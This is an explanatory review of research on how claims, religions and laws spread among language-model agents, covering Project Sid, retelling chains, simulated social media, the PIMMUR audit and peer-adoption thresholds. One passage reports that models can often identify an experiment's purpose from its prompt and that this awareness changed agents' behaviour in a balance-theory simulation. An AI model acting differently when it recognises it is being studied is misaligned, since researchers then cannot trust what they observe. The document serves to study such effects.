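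The differences between towns are the most interesting of these results, because a model shared by all the agents should push every town towards the same themes and so can't explain the differences on its own. But the towns were not identical from the start. The agents' memories describe Woodhaven as a village in a forest, which gives its residents a reason to talk about ecology. Apart from the priests in Meadowbrook, residents had randomly generated personalities, so Clearwater may have had a few more mischievous ones. Altera could have tested this by rerunning the simulation with the same residents in different towns. If Clearwater's residents played pranks wherever they lived, personality would be the likely cause. If the favourite themes changed between runs with the same residents in the same places, chance and mutual influence would be better explanations.

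### Three influencers and a vote on tax

For the tax experiment, Altera built a village with a written constitution, 25 ordinary constituents and three influencers. A further agent, the election manager, stayed in a remote location and handled the voting. Each run lasted 20 minutes:

1. For the first ten minutes, the constitution set a tax of 20%. There were five tax rounds, two minutes apart, in which agents had 20 seconds to put part of their belongings into a community chest. There were no guards or police to enforce payment.
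2. After five minutes, constituents and influencers gave their opinions on the constitution.
3. A minute later, the election manager turned these opinions into proposed amendments. The constituents voted on them at the seven-minute mark.
4. At ten minutes, all agents received the updated constitution, and five more tax rounds followed.

The three influencers all opposed the tax in some runs and all supported it in others. Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, had instructions to approach other agents and argue for a rate of about 5–10%. Lira, a pro-tax influencer, believed the rate should be at least 25%.

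Altera ran the experiment four times with each kind of influencer and did the same under two control conditions, for 24 runs in all. In one control, it froze the constitution, so the opinions and votes had no effect on the law. In the other, it removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules and kept only memory, the Cognitive Controller and the module that carries out actions.

| Condition | Tax paid after the update, pro-tax influencers | Tax paid after the update, anti-tax influencers |
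|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution can change | Up | Down |
| Full agents, constitution frozen | No change | No change |
| Reduced agents, constitution can change | Up | Up |

In one anti-tax run, the new constitution lowered the rate to 5–10%, and the average payment fell from 20% of an agent's belongings to 9%.

The contrast between pro-tax and anti-tax runs is good evidence of influence. The agents used the same model in both, so the model alone can't explain why payments rose in one and fell in the other. The four repeats also make it less likely that the difference was due to chance.

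The influencers' campaign changed what agents said about the law and how they voted, but it didn't persuade them to pay more or less than the law required. In the frozen-constitution runs, influencers could talk to constituents throughout, and payments stayed where they were. In the runs where the constitution was updated, constituents paid about 20% before the update, although the influencers had been campaigning from the start, and payments changed once the law had changed. Yang told Mitchell that this obedience came from the language model's common sense, which includes the assumption that people should follow laws.

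The software gave all 25 constituents the new constitution at the same moment, much as the villagers in *Infected Smallville* all received the swine flu article, so the fall in payments did not itself show an idea spreading from agent to agent. Any spread between agents had to happen earlier, in the five minutes before they gave their opinions or the two minutes between then and the vote.

Even there, the influencers could get their views onto the ballot without persuading anyone, because they also submitted opinions on the constitution and the election manager's prompt asked for amendments that reflected all the opinions it received. The 5–10% in the new law exactly matches the range in Thorin's instructions. Constituents may have heard the figure, agreed and repeated it in their own opinions, or it may have come straight from the influencers' submissions, with an agreeable electorate voting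 for whatever was on the ballot. Altera reports that constituents' opinions as well as their votes leaned the influencers' way, which is evidence of persuasion. Runs in which the influencers could talk but not submit opinions would show how much of the effect depended on their submissions.

There is also no run without influencers, so although the two campaigns clearly led to different results, we can't tell how far each moved the constituents from what they would have chosen on their own. The rise under both campaigns in the reduced agents suggests that some constituents may favour higher taxes by default. It also suggests that influence depends on the modules Altera removed, but because several were removed at once, the result doesn't identify which ones matter.

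### What the company and the press added

The published results on religion and memes in Project Sid come from a 500-agent run, although accounts of the project usually mention 1,000 agents. Altera did run worlds of that size, but did not use them for these results because they overloaded the Minecraft server and agents intermittently stopped responding. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, which summarises coverage of the September 2024 launch video, quotes the company's claim of a first simulation with more than 1,000 agents. The discussion section of *Project Sid* adds to the confusion by linking the work on culture and religion to simulations of a thousand agents. A photo caption in BBC Science Focus says a thousand agents built their society for days, whereas the 500-agent run took two and a half hours.

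The best-known story about the priests is that they bribed people. According to Slashdot, the launch video claimed that the simulation's most active trader was the priest, who was paying townsfolk to convert. Later coverage expanded the story. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* describes "crooked priests" who bribed others to gain an unfair advantage, and BBC Science Focus says a few citizens became corrupt and bribed their peers for influence.

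Altera's technical report doesn't mention bribery or give any figures on trade by priests. The company ran these worlds daily, so the bribery story may come from a different run. Norman and the lazy agent Nona both started with 16 diamonds, so the printed settings don't suggest that priests were richer than other agents. If priests did bribe agents to convert, some of those counted as converts may have used the keywords in exchange for goods.

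Some coverage also gave the impression that the religion arose by itself. *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, wrote that agents developed personalities, preferences and roles after a nudge from text prompts and with "no further inputs from their human creators". TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* said the characters "suddenly found religion", but later explained that a small group of priests had seeded it. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* more accurately said that the testers got some agents to spread the religion.

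In the limitations section of its report, Altera says that its agents can't see and are poor at spatial reasoning, which makes it hard for them to find their way around or build together. They also lack strong innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community. Because their language models learned from human writing, Altera concludes that the agents can't show how institutions such as democracy or money would emerge from nothing. The same reasoning applies to religion, because the priests were instructed to spread theirs and its content came from human writing.

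One of the team's most fun discoveries, according to Yang, began when the company's technology chief logged in to a daily run and found torches all over the ground. Yang told Mitchell that the team traced the torches to some agents who could not find certain villagers and had reported them to the mayor as lost. The mayor decided on a search party and told its son, a recent convert to the pasta religion. The son combined the search with an event the pasta priest was holding, and persuaded others to plant torches as a beacon for the missing villagers. Yang called this "completely emergent", and added that the company had told the priest to spread the religion and the mayor to run the town.

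The story is an anecdote that the company chose because it was fun, and the company has published no data from the run it comes from. However, the story describes a religious event changing what agents did, which the keyword count can't detect.

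## Retelling and news sharing compared with people

Smallville and Project Sid had no human comparison group, so we can't use them to judge whether ideas spread among agents as they would among people. Two other kinds of experiment do compare agents with people. In retelling experiments, a language model rewrites stories that psychologists had already tested on human volunteers. In news-sharing simulations, agents use a simulated social media platform, and researchers compare the results with records of real users.

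Agents keep and pass on some of the same things people do. How closely they match people depends heavily on the wording of their instructions, and a September 2026 audit found that many simulations come close to writing the expected result into the prompt.

### How a retelling chain works

A retelling chain is a laboratory version of the telephone game. The first participant reads a text and writes a new version, the second receives only that version and rewrites it, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932. Anything one participant leaves out is lost to everyone later in the chain, so a slight preference that all participants share can add up to a large change.

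*From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a typical experiment with people, in which 1,080 participants from the UK formed 360 chains of three. Half of the chains started from a story with a negative, disgusting or threatening detail, and the other half from the same story with a neutral detail. In one story, a disease breaks out in a fictional hospital, and the disgusting version gives contaminated faeces as the likely source. Because the two versions differ only in that detail, it must explain any consistent difference in how people retell them.

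Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used stories from five earlier experiments but replaced the human participants with ChatGPT (the 9 January 2023 version). They asked the model to summarise each story and make it shorter, leaving out information if necessary, then repeated the request twice, each time on the latest summary. They ran five chains per experiment and checked which details of the original remained at each step.

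One of the stories is about a girl flying to Australia. She sits close to a man with a nasty cold and gets moved to business class. She also sees a man take an old woman's bag, which could be a kindness or a theft. The chain below uses these details, but the wording, the name, the lunch and the broken screen are invented.

| Step | Text | Negative details kept | Positive details kept | The bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
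| Original | Kate was flying to Australia. The man next to her had a nasty cold and her screen was broken. Lunch was delicious. She saw a man take an old woman's bag. Later, a steward moved her to business class. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Unclear |
| 1 | On her flight to Australia, Kate sat next to a man with a nasty cold, had a broken screen and saw a man steal an old woman's bag. She later moved to business class. | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Theft |
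| 2 | Kate flew to Australia beside a sick man, with a broken screen. She saw a theft and later moved to business class. | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Theft |
| 3 | Kate had a miserable flight to Australia, with a sick neighbour, a broken screen and a thief on board. | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Theft |

At the first step the model drops the lunch and turns "take" into "steal". The second step can't correct this, because the text it receives doesn't suggest that the man might have been helping. By the third step both negative details survive and neither positive one does. The added word "miserable" doesn't affect the score, which counts only details from the original.

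Each step is a single call to the model, with no persona, memory or goal. The chain therefore tests what the model does to a text, which is only one influence on how a story spreads through a society of agents.

### Which content survived

In all five experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content that people had favoured. The table's last column gives the estimated difference in the share of details kept between the two kinds of content.

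| Content that survived better | Compared with | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | Inconsistent with them | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 6 points |
| Negative | Positive | A passenger nearby has a nasty cold | 12 points |
| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 32 points |
| Threatening | Negative or neutral | A running shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | 52 points |
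| Negative, social or biologically strange | Other content in two invented creation myths | The hairs of a character's chin become spiders | 8 points |

The model also resolved most of the ambiguous details in the flight story negatively, as people had. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested whether the model's biases were in the same direction as people's, not whether they were equally strong.

The largest gap, which is for threats, comes from an experiment with a different set-up. The text was a consumer report on a product that a friend wanted to buy, followed by statements meant to help the friend. A sensible adviser would warn about sprained ankles before fabric that may smell if not cleaned properly, so part of the gap may come from doing the task well.

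ChatGPT's retellings also differed from people's in some ways. People had retained gossip and other social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT clearly retained gossip better. With gender stereotypes, people at the start of a chain had kept more of the details that broke the stereotype, and stereotypical details were favoured only later in the chain. ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical details from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people's biases can arise in attention, memory or communication, while a model's can come only from its training material.

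*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, takes these results as a sign that the biases psychologists see in the laboratory also operate in real-world culture, because models learn from text that people put online. The inference is plausible but indirect, since the request to summarise may also have affected what the model kept, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield didn't vary the wording of their prompt.

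Most of the change happened at the first step, as it had with people, and the model's version was broadly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to reveal the bias. So if a whole population of agents running on this model came to favour the same threatening story, the shared model could be the common cause.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what retellers added, and had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the retellings. Overall emotion stayed stable along the chains. People invented more than ChatGPT did, and some told the story from a different character's perspective. The study suggests that both people and ChatGPT may selectively keep certain negative and social details while adding material that keeps the overall mood steady. A score based only on surviving details misses these inventions,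 which matter when agents talk among themselves. In Smallville, for example, Isabella added an announcement that Sam had never mentioned.

### Drift over fifty retellings

Three steps are too few to see where a text ends up. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of fifty steps. They started with 20 human-written texts, which were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain was assigned one of three tasks, which all its agents performed: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They ran every combination of text and task five times with each of six models, for a total of 1,800 chains.

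Software scored each text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. To summarise where a property was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value in the original text:

final value = I + s × initial value

Perez and colleagues then asked what would happen if the final text of one chain started the next, and so on. If s is between −1 and 1, the values approach I/(1 − s) wherever they start. They call this point an attractor, a term from the study of cultural evolution, and define its strength as 1 − s.

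As an invented example, suppose a text's length after fifty retellings is 300 + 0.7 × its initial length, and the same formula applies to each further fifty. A text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,700 after fifty retellings, 1,490 after a hundred and 1,343 after a hundred and fifty. A text of 400 characters grows to 580, then 706, then 794. Both move towards 300/(1 − 0.7) = 1,000 characters. The strength of this pull is 1 − s, where s is the slope, so here it is 0.3. If s were only 0.05, fifty retellings would remove nearly all the effect of the original length.

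The main results were:

- Toxicity fell towards zero very quickly and had stronger attractors than the other three properties.
- The freer the task, the stronger the attraction. Continuing a text produced the strongest, followed by taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing the weakest. The two freer tasks also pulled texts towards a more positive tone than rephrasing did.
- Models differed in direction as well as strength. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

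In these results, the first retelling often didn't show how a text would change later. In most combinations of model, task and property, later texts differed significantly from those after the first retelling, more often so in the freer tasks. Reading difficulty, for example, could stay the same after one retelling and then change dramatically. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic after one retelling, but by the ninth, Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Summaries probably settle sooner because only a limited amount can be removed from a text.

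The rise in positive tone is compatible with the survival of negative details because the two studies measured different things. A summary of a bad flight can keep the sick neighbour and the theft, while an agent asked to write a new story inspired by the same flight can add a happy ending. The kind of content that retelling favours therefore depends on whether agents are told to condense, reword or build on a message.

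The strength measure shows how thoroughly a chain has lost the influence of its starting text, not necessarily how alike the texts have become. If the final values were scattered at random, with no relation to the original ones, s would be zero and the strength would be 1. With the two Llama models, positivity ended up clustered around two separate values. A straight line fitted to these chains gives a single attractor, which may lie between the clusters, where there are few texts.

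All six models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well have different attractors. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that the attractors for length and difficulty had moved.

In a telephone game published in 2025, Liu and co-authors told 15 agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), the audit of simulated societies, describes two reruns, one without that instruction and one in which agents had to be as inaccurate as possible. The message lost its original meaning significantly faster when agents were not asked to be accurate.

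The audit found no significant difference between agents given no instruction and agents told to be inaccurate. However, the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.079), so it is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike. The audit's introduction also lists message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under stricter conditions, but in its own rerun the decay sped up and the high accuracy disappeared instead.

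*The PIMMUR Principles* raises a more basic objection to chains of this kind, including those of Perez and colleagues. People who pass on a rumour have usually forgotten part of it and fitted the rest to what they already believed. An agent in these chains rewrites the previous text while it can still see it, without first having to store it in memory.

### News on a simulated platform

In a retelling chain, each teller has exactly one listener. On social media, a post may reach thousands of people or nobody, and each reader decides whether to pass it on. OASIS, a simulator by Yang and colleagues, imitates such platforms with up to a million agents. They compared its cascades with real ones from Twitter by size (the number of accounts that take part), depth (the number of steps in the longest chain of shares from the original post) and breadth (the largest number of accounts that are the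 same number of steps from the original post).

Two cascades of the same size can spread differently. If twelve followers share a post directly from its author and nobody shares it from them, the cascade has 13 accounts, a depth of 1 and a breadth of 12. If the post instead passes through 13 accounts in a single chain, the cascade is the same size but has a depth of 12 and a breadth of 1. A simulation that matches only the size of real cascades may therefore misrepresent how news passes from agent to agent.

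To test for herding in OASIS, Yang and colleagues gave comments on a simulated Reddit an initial like or dislike and recorded whether other agents followed it. Larooij and Törnberg report in their review of 35 generative simulations that the agents followed the first vote more than people do. According to the review, the likely reason is that people judge more critically, but this is a guess. The agents might also have followed the vote because they were trained to be agreeable, or because their prompt made votes more noticeable than they are on a real page. Any of these would make OASIS exaggerate how much an early vote influences people.

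The review describes other comparisons with real users. Gao and colleagues checked whether each agent did the same thing as the corresponding user, who had shared a post, written a new one or done nothing. In FPS, a simulation of fake news by Liu and co-authors, fake political news spread faster than fake news on other subjects, which they considered consistent with earlier research on people. Agreement on which topics spread faster is easier to achieve than a match with particular cascades, because a model can rank topics correctly and still be far off on how many people each one reaches.

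Models also write longer, more polite and more articulate replies than people do, according to comparisons cited by Larooij and Törnberg. Along with the rapid loss of toxicity in telephone chains, this suggests that a post that spreads among people because it is insulting could lose its appeal in a simulation where agents reword it. This wouldn't happen if they forwarded the original unchanged.

### Six conditions for a claim about people

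*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six conditions that a simulation should meet before researchers draw conclusions from it about human society. Their initials form the name. The audit applied them to 576 studies in 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. For each condition, the table gives the share of studies that met it, counting only those that reported enough to judge. The last column covers 31 studies on how information and misinformation spread.

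| Condition | What it requires | All studies | Diffusion studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% | 89% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other rather than to figures supplied by the researcher | 93% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information from round to round | 84% | 57% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 47% | 35% |
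| Unawareness | Agents can't work out which experiment they are in | 38% | 31% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about people, not just with a theory | 36% | 69% |

At least 91% of the studies broke one or more of the six conditions, and only 14 met them all. Studies of diffusion do unusually well on realism, perhaps because researchers can use records from platforms. They do worse than average on memory, minimal control and unawareness.

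To test whether models were unaware of a study's purpose, the audit gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the simulation was for. They answered correctly 65% of the time, compared with 51% for older models in an earlier pilot. The audit concludes that the problem is growing as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the different selection of studies.

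A model that can identify an experiment when asked isn't necessarily aware of it while acting as an agent. The best evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from Cisneros-Velarde's simulation of friendships and enmities, which tested balance theory. The theory holds, for example, that two friends should have the same enemies. The original prompts listed who was friends with whom, and 61% of the groups of three agents ended up balanced. Some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When the audit hid the labels and had agents infer relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34%. Conversation alone made almost no difference. The share dropped when the audit gave agents varied profiles and concealed the experiment's purpose, and concealment was associated with the larger drop.

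The figures for minimal control are less reliable, because language models did the judging and disagreed widely. The share of studies judged free of steering was 28% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 73% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to count personality traits in a prompt as steering, while the human judges accepted such traits as a normal way to make agents differ. The estimate that about half of all prompts steer their agents is therefore rough.

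A fake-news simulation published by Liu and co-authors in 2024 was meant to test whether agents develop confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. But its prompt told the agents that people often have this bias and that they should show it too. When an audit removed this instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. When the audit repeated the comparison with reworded prompts, the gap was still 16 percentage points.

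A third of the agents still believed the news, although the audit describes this result as a collapse. The result does undermine the claim that the original level of belief arose by itself. Belief also depended on the subject of the news. Without the instruction, agents used basic geography to reject a false claim about hurricanes at the equator, and nearly all runs on this kind of scientific misinformation reached complete disbelief within five rounds.

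Herding also weakened when the audit replaced vote counts with a round-table discussion. Cho and colleagues had told an agent how many of its peers chose each answer to a question and recorded whether it changed its own. The odds of switching were about one and a half times as high with the counts as with the discussion. But a count is clearer than a conversation, so agents may have switched less often simply because they were less sure what the others thought. The objection to giving agents a tally is also much weaker for a simulated social media platform, such as OASIS, than for a simulated village, because people on social media do see counts of likes.

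Of the audit's five reruns, which included the telephone game, one confirmed the original result. In the original study, De Marzo and colleagues added agents to a network one at a time, showed them how many friends everyone had, and let each choose its own. A few agents ended up with far more connections than the rest, as happens in many human networks. The audit used 300 agents instead of 2,500 and had them talk to each other without seeing friend counts, and a similarly unequal network emerged.

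### Whether better simulations could answer the critics

In their review, Larooij and Törnberg trace these problems to an older debate. Social scientists have simulated societies with simple rule-following agents since the 1970s, and critics have long complained that such models can be made to produce almost any result and are hard to check against reality. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make these problems worse, because nobody can say exactly why a model gives a particular answer.

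A review of 35 papers found that 15 relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Most based their results on a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that the review considers necessary.

Comparing a simulation with real data may not test the mechanism being studied. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new feed algorithm would slow down rumours, and they show that their agents' posts read like real posts. The result depends on when agents react to each other and how the algorithm changes what they see, and similar wording is weak evidence that the simulation gets either right. Larooij and Törnberg ask for evidence that a simulation gets right the particular mechanism it is meant to study.

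In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic. They claim that their simulator, Light Society, has high fidelity, and they address the objection about single runs. In their main experiment, the best-connected 20% of the billion agents act as influencers. In each round, 1% of these influencers try to sway the agents connected to them on a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". A small neural network trained to imitate a language model's answers replaces most calls to the model itself.

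When half of the influencers agreed with that statement and the rest were neutral, the population moved towards agreement. When half disagreed and the rest were neutral, it moved only as far as neutrality. For the claim that the Earth is flat, the population moved towards disagreement even though half of the influencers supported it and none opposed it. The first two results are good evidence of influence, because only the influencers' opinions differed between them. The third suggests that seeds have trouble spreading a claim that the model's training contradicts, as with the hurricanes at the equator.

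Five full-scale repeats of the flat-Earth run gave almost identical results, with a spread of at most 0.006% of the average. In a smaller version with a million agents, where half the decisions came from live calls to a language model, the spread was still below half a percent. Guan and colleagues also varied the network, the language the agents communicate in, and the small network that stands in for the language model.

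This shows that the simulation is stable, but not that it is accurate. The billion agents share 10,000 demographic profiles, about 100,000 agents to each, and averages over groups that large hardly vary. If the language model is wrong about how people respond to influencers, every run will repeat the error. Guan and colleagues test the fidelity of the diffusion experiment by comparing the small neural network with the language model it imitates. Comparing the simulation with records of real people changing their minds would be a much harder test.

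The critics accept some uses of these simulations. Larooij and Törnberg accept that much of this work is an early proof of concept, and think language models could help to study things that rule-following agents can't, such as the role of stories in social life. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that only examine how a given group of machines behaves. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether agents on a real network will pass on a false claim can give the test agents whatever instructions that network's agents have, but the paper's conditions apply if the experimenter then claims that people would do the same.

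To achieve unawareness, the audit suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, since that text should contain nothing about experiments devised later. These models would be poor stand-ins for social media users, however, because text that predates balance theory also predates Twitter.

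## How many peers it takes before an agent adopts a claim

In Smallville and Project Sid, researchers planted an idea, let the simulation run and counted the agents that adopted it. Two studies from late 2026 instead measure how likely a single agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers hold it. They then use this adoption curve to predict how a whole network of such agents will behave.

This is hard to do with people, who remember questions they have already answered, but an agent without memory answers each time as if it were the first. Baumann and Starnini add that an agent gets the same prompt in the measurement as in the network, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it.

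Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how agents' answers change with the share of peers who disagree. They asked agents yes-or-no questions on subjects such as green energy, told each agent what percentage of its peers had answered the opposite, and asked for a final answer. The resulting curves were S-shaped. Low levels of disagreement had little effect, then a small increase changed most answers, and further increases added little. The threshold depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it changed its answer, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed.

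### Tomorrow's weather in Boston

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, by Tathagata Banerjee and Nima Moghaddas, uses claims such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". A model can't know the answer from its training, the claim has no moral content, and changing the temperature changes how plausible it is. Banerjee and Moghaddas treated 22°C as plausible, 35°C as borderline and 45°C as implausible. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

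The prompt states that some number k of the agent's 10 peers have accepted the claim as true and that the others have not weighed in. The agent must answer ADOPT or DECLINE. Before a model writes a word, it computes a score for every possible next word, so Banerjee and Moghaddas didn't need to repeat the question. They read off the scores a for ADOPT and d for DECLINE and converted the difference into a probability:

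p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of adoption, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. Calculating this probability for each k from 0 to 10 traces the curve. The threshold is the value of k where the curve crosses 50%, which can fall between whole numbers.

Less plausible claims needed more peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas repeated the experiment with a second model, Mistral-7B, and with claims about tomorrow's commute into Boston (35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours):

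| Peers needed, out of ten | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

How the prompt described the peers mattered at least as much. Qwen needed 3 peers to adopt a plausible temperature when the prompt called them professional meteorologists, but 9.4 when the prompt called them people known for spreading rumours.

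The agent's persona could override everything else. A credulous agent accepted even an implausible temperature from a single peer, while hardened and skeptical agents never accepted any, even when all ten peers did. Only the agent with the standard persona weighed how plausible the claim was. An agent also needed many more peers before it accepted 22°C if it had read about a record heat wave in Boston or about a cold snap.

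The standard persona, a reasonable person called Morgan, is a weak point in the design because its description includes the line "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". This nearly describes a threshold, and an agent that follows it will produce an S-shaped curve. It would probably count as steering under the PIMMUR audit. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found the same shape with a prompt that only asked agents to take their peers' answers into account, so the persona can't be the whole explanation. The line also doesn't specify how many peers are enough, so the position of the threshold is more informative than the shape of the curve.

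Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that the claim, the source and the persona all act through coherence, their term for how well the new claim fits with what the agent already accepts. They measured the thresholds for 27 combinations of the three. Adding a separate contribution from each explained 92% of the variation, and in a second analysis a single dimension captured 98%.

The second figure adds little to the first. If the contributions add up, changing the source shifts the threshold by the same number of peers for every claim. Because the analysis subtracts each claim's average before looking for dimensions, it would then find exactly one dimension, regardless of what the contributions had in common. The additive result is still useful because it means a good source can make up for an implausible claim. It doesn't show that the model has an internal measure of coherence, and Banerjee and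 Moghaddas acknowledge that they measured only behaviour.

### Clustered networks of agents and of people

An S-shaped curve suggests complex contagion, which should spread further on clustered networks. To test this, Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in a ring, each linked to its six nearest neighbours, and compared this with a network whose links they had rewired at random. They seeded three or four agents with the claim that it would be 36°C and ran each version 100 times. At each of 15 steps, every undecided agent received an updated count of believers and another chance to adopt the claim.

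The claim reached 67% of agents on average in the clustered networks and 43% in the random ones. Individual runs varied a lot. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one from each kind of network, the claim spread further in the clustered network a little over two thirds of the time. The averages were 83% and 65% with Mistral, and 62% and 48% with the commute claim.

Banerjee and Moghaddas chose 36°C because it lies near the border between claims that die out and claims that take over. Away from that border, the shape of the network could hardly matter, so the gap of 24 percentage points is probably close to the largest they could have found. They also cite work on people showing that clustering helps only when adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it. Repeated chances to adopt make that condition harder to meet, because an agent with a 5% chance of adopting at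 each step has a 54% chance of adopting within 15 steps, even if it never gains another believing neighbour.

This test is modelled on an experiment with people. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He tracked sign-ups to an online health forum open only to participants. Whenever someone signed up, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same. Centola ran six pairs of networks, one clustered and one random in each pair, for three weeks.

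| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each network | 98 to 144 | 30 |
| Contacts each | 6 or 8 | 6 |
| Seeds | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Reached in clustered networks | 54% | 67% |
| Reached in random networks | 38% | 43% |

Sign-ups also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Clustering helped in both experiments, but the sizes of its effects aren't comparable because Centola couldn't adjust his forum to the conditions where the network would matter most.

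Reinforcement also raised people's chance of signing up gradually, rather than all at once at a threshold. A second email made them significantly more likely to sign up, a third added a smaller amount, and further emails had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many. Each network had only one seed, so the seed's buddies could at first have only one contact who had signed up, and some people must have joined after a single email for anything to spread.

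Reinforcement also affected how long people stayed interested. Of those who joined after one email, fewer than 15% returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two emails and 40% after three.

### Why a consensus outlasts the pressure behind it

In the experiments described so far, agents could adopt a claim but not drop it. For a further experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, this one for abandonment. They told the agent that it currently believed the claim and how many of its ten peers still accepted it, then asked it to choose MAINTAIN or ABANDON.

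They then added a committed minority, agents that never abandon the claim, and raised its share of the population in steps from zero to 40%. The claim took over only once the minority was large enough. When they lowered the share back to zero, everyone still believed the claim. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent adopts the claim with a probability of 2% when one of its ten peers believes it and 95% when all ten do. An agent that already believes the claim keeps it with a probability of 99% when all ten peers believe it. If nobody believes the claim at first, adding one or two committed agents makes little difference, because most agents see at most one believer. If everybody believes it, about one agent in a hundred drops it at each step. That agent still sees ten believers, so it most likely adopts the claim again at the next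 step.

Removing the committed agents' special status doesn't change any agent's prompt, because the prompt gives only the number of believers, with committed and ordinary ones counted equally. By the time that status is removed, the agents are already pressuring each other to believe the claim.

The effect was strongest for implausible claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured the area between the path up and the path down as 0.067 for the plausible temperature, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one. If the population jumped straight from only the committed believers accepting the claim to everyone accepting it, these areas would correspond to committed minorities of roughly 7%, 10% and 30%. An implausible claim needs far more support to get started, but once all of an agent's peers accept it, the agent keeps it almost as reliably as a plausible one.

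The population therefore has two stable states, one with few believers and one where nearly everyone believes. This also explains why, in a separate set of runs, the same moderately plausible claim could take over in one run and die out in another under the same conditions. Even with a precisely measured curve, a researcher can only forecast the probability that such a claim will take over.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a consensus on a false claim can persist after the support for the claim is removed. They conclude that a false belief may be hard to correct once a population of agents has settled on it, but they didn't test a correction. No agent argued for a different temperature, and the experiment never reached the next day, when a thermometer would have settled the matter. The next section covers committed minorities that try to replace one convention with another in naming games.

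### Two contacts in ten, twenty in a hundred

Each agent in the ring had six contacts, but its prompt always mentioned ten peers. The software converted the fraction of contacts who believed the claim into a number out of ten, so two believers among six contacts became about three in ten. This conversion assumes that only the fraction matters. Baumann and Starnini tested that assumption directly and found that it was false.

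They tested four political posts on the model mistral:7b, using the prompt described earlier, in which an agent that wants to maximise engagement decides whether to share a post. They defined f(m, k) as the probability that an agent shares the post at a single exposure when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. To estimate f, they ran the prompt 200 times for every m at each of 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

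When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent would adopt its claim was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

A fixed number of contacts doesn't explain the answers either. The next table gives the point at which sharing becomes more likely than not, as a range across the four posts.

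| Accounts the agent follows | Fraction that must have shared | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

An agent that follows more accounts needs more of them to share the post before it adopts the claim, but the number needed grows much more slowly than the number it follows. An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), measured how strongly agents follow a majority when every agent can see all the others. It found that agents on a given model stop reaching agreement above a certain group size.

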